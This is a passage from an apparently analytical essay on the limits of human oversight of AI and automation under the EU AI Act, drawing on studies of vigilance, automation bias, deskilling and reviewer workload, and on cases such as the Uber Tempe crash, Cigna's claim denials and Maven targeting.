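Professionals show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as stubborn. Targets are also rarer in real searches than in most laboratory ones. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for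 radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all of these misses, because a small tumour or a well-hidden weapon is hard to find even when such targets are common.

If the effect carries over to AI, people will miss a larger share of a system's errors as it becomes more accurate. Suppose a ranking tool scores 100 of 1,000 applicants wrongly, and the recruiter misses errors at Wolfe's rate of 16%. She catches 84 and misses 16. An improved version scores only 10 applicants wrongly, but she misses 30% of those errors, so she catches 7 and misses 3.

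Applicants as a group are much better off with the improved tool. But if it scores an applicant wrongly, the chance that the recruiter will notice is now 70%, down from 84%. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has shown that recruiters miss wrong scores at the same rate as volunteers miss objects in luggage. The risk is that an organisation keeps counting on the old catch rate after the tool improves, or removes other safeguards because a person is watching.

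### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

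Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

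Taking over is also difficult. Manual skills fade without use, and an operator needs time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

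Bainbridge also identified a problem that remains even if the person pays attention. If a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the human has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". The problem applies less to the recruiter, who can read a CV and form her own view, than to someone checking a system that outperforms the specialists.

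Later research supports much of this but not the strict half-hour limit. Mackworth's observers got worse but were still useful, and breaks helped them. Klein and Feltmate also report that by 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that performance does not decline over time when signals stay visible. A warning is therefore easier to monitor if it stays on the screen until somebody deals with it than if it flashes briefly, although the low-prevalence effect remains.

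The evidence on reliability is more mixed. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people received automated advice that was sometimes wrong. Overall, the system's reliability made no significant difference to how often they rejected wrong advice. Higher reliability went with fewer rejections of wrong advice only among participants who had the more transparent version. *Transparent systems, opaque results* adds that people generally rely on accurate automation more as it improves, but still less than its accuracy warrants. These findings are compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because the same overseer can reject good outputs and still accept the rare bad one.

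Strauch's later review borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, and adds the verdict "Still Unresolved After All These Years". People who use AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps, have recently described a similar problem. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked the agent's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others kept prompting and approving actions without thinking about the content, and some did not notice at the time that they were checking less. Participants also checked more when the stakes were high, so some of the reduction in checking was a sensible use of limited time.

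Such accounts describe how people think they behave, but they don't measure how many errors people miss. Experiments that measure error detection over hours of watching a current AI system are hard to find, so the argument still rests largely on evidence from older automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) nevertheless recommends rotating people between tasks because of the danger.

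### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

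| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; software predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
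| 1.5 | Software detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency, but holds back hard braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

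The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist, and relied on the operator to deal with real ones.

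An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car in time. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have been enough. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

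The streaming began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so this was not simply the vigilance decrement that Mackworth measured, in which attention fades during a watch. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and may have learned that little happened when she looked away, though one crash cannot establish that explanation. Other operators also broke the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators using phones, even though it checked the camera recordings infrequently.

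Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. Uber described this to the NTSB as an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. The change also removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard or objected to the phone.

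The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's rules required a break only after four and a half hours of driving, nine times as long as the period in which the performance of Mackworth's observers declined most.

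Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This simple automatic safeguard might have protected the pedestrian better than the human operator did.

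### What an Article 14 duty would have changed

EU law regulates the approval of road vehicles separately, so Article 14 would not have applied directly to a car like this. A duty with the same wording would have had a limited effect, because Uber already met much of it. The operator could take control by steering, braking or pressing a button, as points (d) and (e) require. She had completed three weeks of training that covered the system's limitations, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Uber's rules already banned phones, and a reminder about automation bias would have added one more instruction.

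Point (a), on detecting anomalies, is more promising. For more than four seconds, the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead without alerting the operator. But an alert when it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late, because the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. A useful alert would have had to sound earlier, while the classification was still uncertain, and would probably have sounded on many harmless occasions too.

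The best legal argument would rest on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). A regulator could have argued that suppressing emergency braking and relying on one person whom nobody checked was not effective oversight. It could also have argued that the second operator was "necessary support" under Article 26(2). But someone who checked only for the five abilities in Article 14(4) might well have approved the car.

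### How watchers differ

The average curve in a vigilance experiment doesn't show the large differences between people, or between one day and the next for the same person. Sleep is among the best-studied causes of these differences. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, people press a key as soon as a timer starts, and researchers count responses slower than half a second as lapses. Klein and Feltmate report that partial or total sleep loss has moderate to large effects on this test, even in three-minute versions.

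The effect of sleep loss also depends on the task. In experiments in the 1950s, Robert Wilkinson found that one night without sleep impaired performance on long, monotonous tests but not on complex or stimulating tasks. A tired recruiter may therefore interview applicants well but check rankings badly.

Shift work can add to the problem, because night workers must stay alert when their bodies are ready for sleep, and they often sleep less during the day. But a person working at night is not necessarily tired. The Tempe operator started work at 7:30 p.m., but she'd had a chance to sleep for seven hours the night before, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor.

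Medication can improve or impair attention. Sedating antihistamines and some drugs for anxiety can make people drowsy, while stimulants can slow the decline in attention over a long watch. The effect depends on the dose, the time of day and how used the person is to the drug. Someone whose medication controls a condition may also keep watch better with it than without it, so the name of a drug on a form is a poor guide to how well the person will perform.

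Older adults tend to respond more slowly than younger adults in attention tests, but they also tend to report less mind-wandering. Slower responses matter a great deal when a driver must brake within two seconds, but hardly at all when an overseer has ten minutes to read a CV.

*Mind wandering during attention performance* compared people with many and few symptoms of inattention, a feature of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), during a reading task. Those with many symptoms reported more mind-wandering in the first half. In the second half the groups were equal, because mind-wandering had risen sharply among those with few symptoms. On this measure, an employer who chose a watcher for having few symptoms would have gained no advantage in the second half of the session. The experiment grouped people by symptoms rather than diagnosis, and it measured neither missed errors nor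 performance at work.

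## Does expertise protect an overseer from automation bias?

Experts accept fewer wrong recommendations from a machine than beginners do, but they still accept many. This matters because Article 26(2) of the AI Act relies on the overseer's competence. Accepting wrong recommendations is a separate problem from losing attention during a long watch, since a recruiter can be alert, interested and well trained and still let the machine's answer replace her own.

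### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the overseer follows wrong advice, as when the ranking tool puts a man without the required licence first and the recruiter invites him although his CV shows he lacks it. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the tool ranks a strong applicant 212th and the recruiter never opens that applicant's CV.

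The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed this distinction in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits. In one of their experiments, students who monitored simulated flight instruments without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events requiring action. Students whose aid failed to announce the same events responded to only 59% of them, although the gauges still showed them. In another experiment, airline pilots in a simulator received a false message that an engine was on fire. All of them shut the engine down, even though their other instruments showed nothing wrong.

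In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and attributed both errors to how people divide their attention. People with several things to do give less attention to a task that a machine already covers. They may never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, or may look without taking it in. On this account, expertise helps a person interpret evidence but doesn't make her look for it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both novices and experts show the bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

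### What experts do with wrong advice

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

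| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the advice was right. Experience helped only when the advice was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These figures don't measure how often radiologists miss cancers in practice, because the researchers made nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong, and a rating that is off by one category is not always a missed cancer.

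Another experiment used a real AI system and also measured how much its advice helped when it was right. Researchers in Beijing had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. Because each clinician read every scan both ways, the researchers could count the cases in which a clinician was right without the AI but wrong with its incorrect advice. They found 132 such cases in 8,000 readings. The clinicians made 290 mistakes in total with the AI's help, and the researchers attributed 45.5% of them to automation bias.

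Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, treats this percentage as an example of Article 14(4)(b) failing. But the percentage is high partly because the AI removed so many other mistakes. It corrected 833 wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. When the AI was wrong and a clinician had been right without it, the clinician kept the right answer about three times in four. Some of the 132 changes may also have been due to chance, because clinicians sometimes switched from a wrong answer to the right one on scans where the AI was wrong, and its advice can hardly have caused that.

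| Clinicians | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Answers corrected per person | Answers spoiled per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine specialists | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 |

The specialists were misled about a third as often as the clinicians from outside the field, though they also gained the least. The clinicians in the bottom row had five to ten years of experience in general orthopaedics, yet the AI misled them more often than it misled trainees with one to three years. Practice at this particular judgement seems to have helped, rather than seniority alone. An employer who reads "necessary competence" in Article 26(2) as years in the profession could therefore choose the wrong overseer.

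### Trials with language models

Language models answer in fluent, confident prose, which could make wrong advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Newer trials show that physicians follow wrong advice from these models.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

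The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. Every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the result does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. All of them had also taken the training, which may have helped somewhat but did not make them immune to flawed advice.

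Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from 2026, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's conclusions. But the comparison did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians would have caught.

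### Experts who reject advice

Some experts do resist a machine's mistakes at work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of possible child abuse see an algorithm's risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores for some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied these cases in 2020 and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff also had evidence independent of the score, because they had the caller's account.

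Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands would trust an algorithm more than a person. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. Neither the 1,345 civil servants nor the two groups of citizens were more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. This test is narrower than the mammography experiment, because people who defer equally to an algorithm and a human expert may still defer too much to both.

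Experts can also reject advice that would have helped them. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for trusting an algorithm less than a human even though the algorithm is more accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with access gained little of that advantage. They may have distrusted the model, but they may also have asked it poor questions.

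In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI.

The knee experiment is an exception to that pattern. The AI alone was right on about 91% of scans and the average clinician on 87%, but clinicians using the AI reached 96%. This was possible because the AI and the clinicians often made mistakes on different scans. An overseer contributes most when she is good at judging the cases the system gets wrong, and high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

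### Why professional knowledge did not prevent discrimination

The design of the Joint Research Centre's experiment helps to explain why hiring and lending professionals gave equal weight to fair and unfair recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany first did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. Then 1,411 professionals from the two countries each saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose one from each pair. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and those in banking earned more if the borrower had paid back more.

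One group of professionals decided alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality but still used age and income. A third saw grades from a "generic" AI that also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals still gave its grades as much weight as those of the fair AI. That weight was small. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

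Even this weak influence changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, which seems to have come partly from the professionals themselves, since Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their compatriots.

Knowledge of hiring or lending could not help much, for several reasons. An experienced recruiter may be good at judging a person in an interview, but little in her work teaches her to predict how many sums a stranger will solve. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they could add most by assessing an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, which a table of six characteristics does not show. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well, and without that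 feedback people have few chances to correct their mistakes through experience.

Another reason is that the professionals had to weigh conflicting aims as well as judge facts. They saw themselves as representing their employer, which may be why they put its interests ahead of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. These statements come from only 13 volunteers, but they correspond to the condition that Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. A recruiter who knows that a tool disadvantages women still has to decide whether her job allows her to act on this, and she cannot settle that by learning more about recruitment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws a similar conclusion and recommends training and a change in organisational culture alongside technical measures.

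### Explanations

Article 14(4)(c) refers to interpretation tools, but experiments give limited support to many designers' hope that overseers will spot a bad recommendation if they can see the reasons for it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) presents such explanations as a particular strength of language models, because a physician can read the reasoning behind a diagnosis and check it.

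In 2021 Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a computer's recommendation. They compared the choices with those of a panel of expert psychopharmacologists. The recommendations did not improve the clinicians' choices overall. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse than they had without a recommendation.

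Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations in a 2023 survey of clinicians across 13 American states. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, each of the 572 clinicians saw nine descriptions of hospital patients. Some saw predictions from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and some of those also saw an explanation, which was an image marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the image and by 9.1 points with it. The difference was not statistically significant.

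Explaining a system to people and giving them practice with it may not help either. In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers report an experiment in which people were told how an algorithm worked and used it for several rounds, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

An explanation can make either a right or a wrong answer sound reasonable. The explanation helps if the overseer compares it with the evidence, but that takes time and attention that an overseer with automation bias tends to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. The recruiter can quickly test the explanation "no forklift licence" by opening the CV, but she has no comparable way to test "low predicted team fit".

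### Warnings and training

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues, people who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer errors of commission but just as many errors of omission. This may be because training teaches people to question a machine's output, and with an error of omission there is no output to question. Two people working together also made as many errors of both kinds as one person alone. That is a reason for caution about Article 14(5), which relies on two people to verify a biometric match, although they must check it separately.

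The wording of a warning also matters. In 2023 Kunar and Watson had people search mammogram images with a computer aid that sometimes marked the wrong place or missed a cancer. A mild statement about the aid's drawbacks made no difference. A stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced over-reliance, even when cancers were rarer. So warnings can work, but a sentence in a manual is probably closer to the mild version.

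Before the knee experiment, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when it displayed low confidence. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was low. Afterwards the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. They knew it made mistakes but thought the mistakes were too obvious to affect them.

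Awareness may have helped the civil servants studied by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Citizens in one of their experiments were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, but the civil servants were not. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but they did not test this explanation.

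### What "remain aware" requires

Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The knee experiment shows why this may achieve little, since a person can know about the bias in general but not recognise it in herself. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the wording leaves out measures that work without raising awareness. A smaller caseload, for example, can make automation bias less likely.

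Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for naming only automation bias. Overseers may also look mainly for evidence that confirms their first impression, or judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind. They may reject sound advice, as the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment often did. Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation in the legislative history for singling out automation bias. They warn that a provider trying to comply might design a system that encourages overseers to doubt it too much. If the system assesses job applicants fairly, that added doubt could lead to more discrimination.

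Laux and Ruschemeier consider it possible that the legislature made this choice because it preferred human mistakes to a transfer of power to machines. This defence fits the Act's concern with human control, but it offers little to an applicant whom a recruiter wrongly rejects against the tool's advice.

Article 14 addresses only the provider, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty. In their view, the competence, training and support that Article 26(2) requires should include whatever an overseer needs to stay aware of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls it.

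Enforcing the duty would be hard. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake unaided. A court would need a pattern of decisions or an expert's opinion on the working conditions, perhaps based on time stamps showing how long each decision took. It would also need to know what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that it will select women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and discrimination law does not treat the provider's threshold as decisive.

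Automation bias also weakens the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise qualify, including certain tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. If people defer to such a tool more than the provider expects, it may influence decisions without coming under Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty covers other biases and keeps up with new findings.

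### Skills that overseers stop practising

An overseer must be able to work out a better answer than the machine's in order to reject it. That skill may fade if she uses it less because the machine does the work. This is called deskilling. The European Parliament raised this concern during the Act's drafting, noting that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills.

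The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

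The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they had the software, and in 22.4% afterwards on days when they worked without it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Factors other than chance and deskilling could also explain the decline. Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study covers 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients also differed somewhat in age and sex, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted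 for both. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may instead have changed how they searched. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, in their 2025 reply *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer "skill reallocation" as the explanation, meaning that doctors practise a task less when a tool reliably does it and turn their attention to other things. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the software fails or misleads them. In a letter printed with theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was helping. They worry that doctors wait for the software's marks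 instead of searching systematically. That habit would cause errors of omission even in doctors whose skill was intact.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed better trials. They added that if doctors get worse at working without the software, a trial that compares them with and without it will exaggerate how much it helps.

A later Norwegian trial did not find this effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors found such growths in more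 patients while they had the software (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but the researchers found no lasting gain or loss after the AI period.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian measure leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish study found no change in detection of the most dangerous ones, so both results would fit if doctors were overlooking mainly small growths. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest decline, and some of its less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

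People who learn with AI from the start may be affected differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without computer-aided detection software, and found that those who had trained with it got better results in their later work. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain much of that result.

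## How many decisions and alarms can one overseer handle?

An expert overseer can correct only the errors she has time to find. Suppose the recruiter has six hours a day to oversee the ranking tool, and the tool scores 600 applicants a day. She then has 36 seconds for each applicant. If a proper check takes five minutes, because she has to read the CV and form her own view before she looks at the score, she can check only 72 applicants a day, or 12%.

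These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any overseer. The share of cases she can check is her working time divided by the time needed to check them all, which is the number of cases times the length of one check.

| Time per check | Checks in six hours | Share of 600 applicants | Overseers needed to check everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 600 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 12% | 9 |
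| 7.5 minutes | 48 | 8% | 13 |

The last row could describe a recruiter whose tools make each check take 50% longer, perhaps because her screen reader has to read a badly labelled table. Her judgement may be as good as her colleague's, but she can properly check 24 fewer applicants a day.

If the recruiter also has to spend ten minutes justifying each override, every override costs her two other checks.

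Gaube and colleagues list available time among the organisational factors that make oversight effective. The EDPS points out that organisations usually automate decisions to speed them up, and cites a 2017 paper by Cummings, which found that time pressure can worsen automation bias. A rushed overseer therefore checks fewer cases and may also check each one less critically.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

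The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published a real example in 2023. The health insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which the company considers it necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays. If they don't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

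According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 100 doctors working six hours a day for those two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

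In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) called this portrayal inaccurate. In a fuller rebuttal, Cigna said it applies PxDx to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews this way, and denies less than 1% of all its claims through the process. It said nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment, and that the patient's doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna added that the software only matches codes and uses no AI, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. The company also said that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim, in groups of no more than 50, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* in the trade publication Becker's.

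These points bear on how much harm the denials did, but the rebuttal doesn't offer a different review time from the 1.2 seconds. The 94% figure doesn't show how long doctors spent either, because it covers claims that the software paid without a doctor. A second might be enough to confirm that two codes differ, but the software has already done that. It is too short to open the patient's file, which a doctor would need to do to decide whether the patient needed the test.

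Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

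Patients have sued. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, which the patients could amend. In August 2026 the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which would give them until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can continue as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether such short reviews are lawful may be more than a year away.

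California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional, not an AI tool alone, to decide that care is medically unnecessary. The law sets no minimum time for this review.

### Targeting with Maven

The time available for each decision is harder to work out in war. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, but armed forces also offer human review as a safeguard. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, uses AI to propose and rank targets and to help match weapons to them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The total reached 13,000 after about a month.

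A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. With ten officers on duty at all times, each target could have had about 14 minutes of one officer's time, and with 100 officers, almost two and a half hours. The number of reviewers is unknown, so the pace of the strikes alone does not prove that the reviews were short. Some of the work was also done earlier. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists before a conflict starts.

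The people responsible for the system agree that a human decides, but say little about how. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI tools sift through vast amounts of data "in seconds" and that humans still make the decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, credited the technology and the service members with 2,000 strikes in 48 hours, and said that planning took a fraction of the time it had in earlier wars of this scale. The head of Palantir's British business said that militaries decide how to use the software, MyJoyOnline reports.

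Maven also runs Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he believes the military obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision", but that Anthropic doesn't know exactly how the military used its models. The Next Web points out that these statements are hard to reconcile, since someone who doesn't know how a model was used can't know whether the principle was obeyed.

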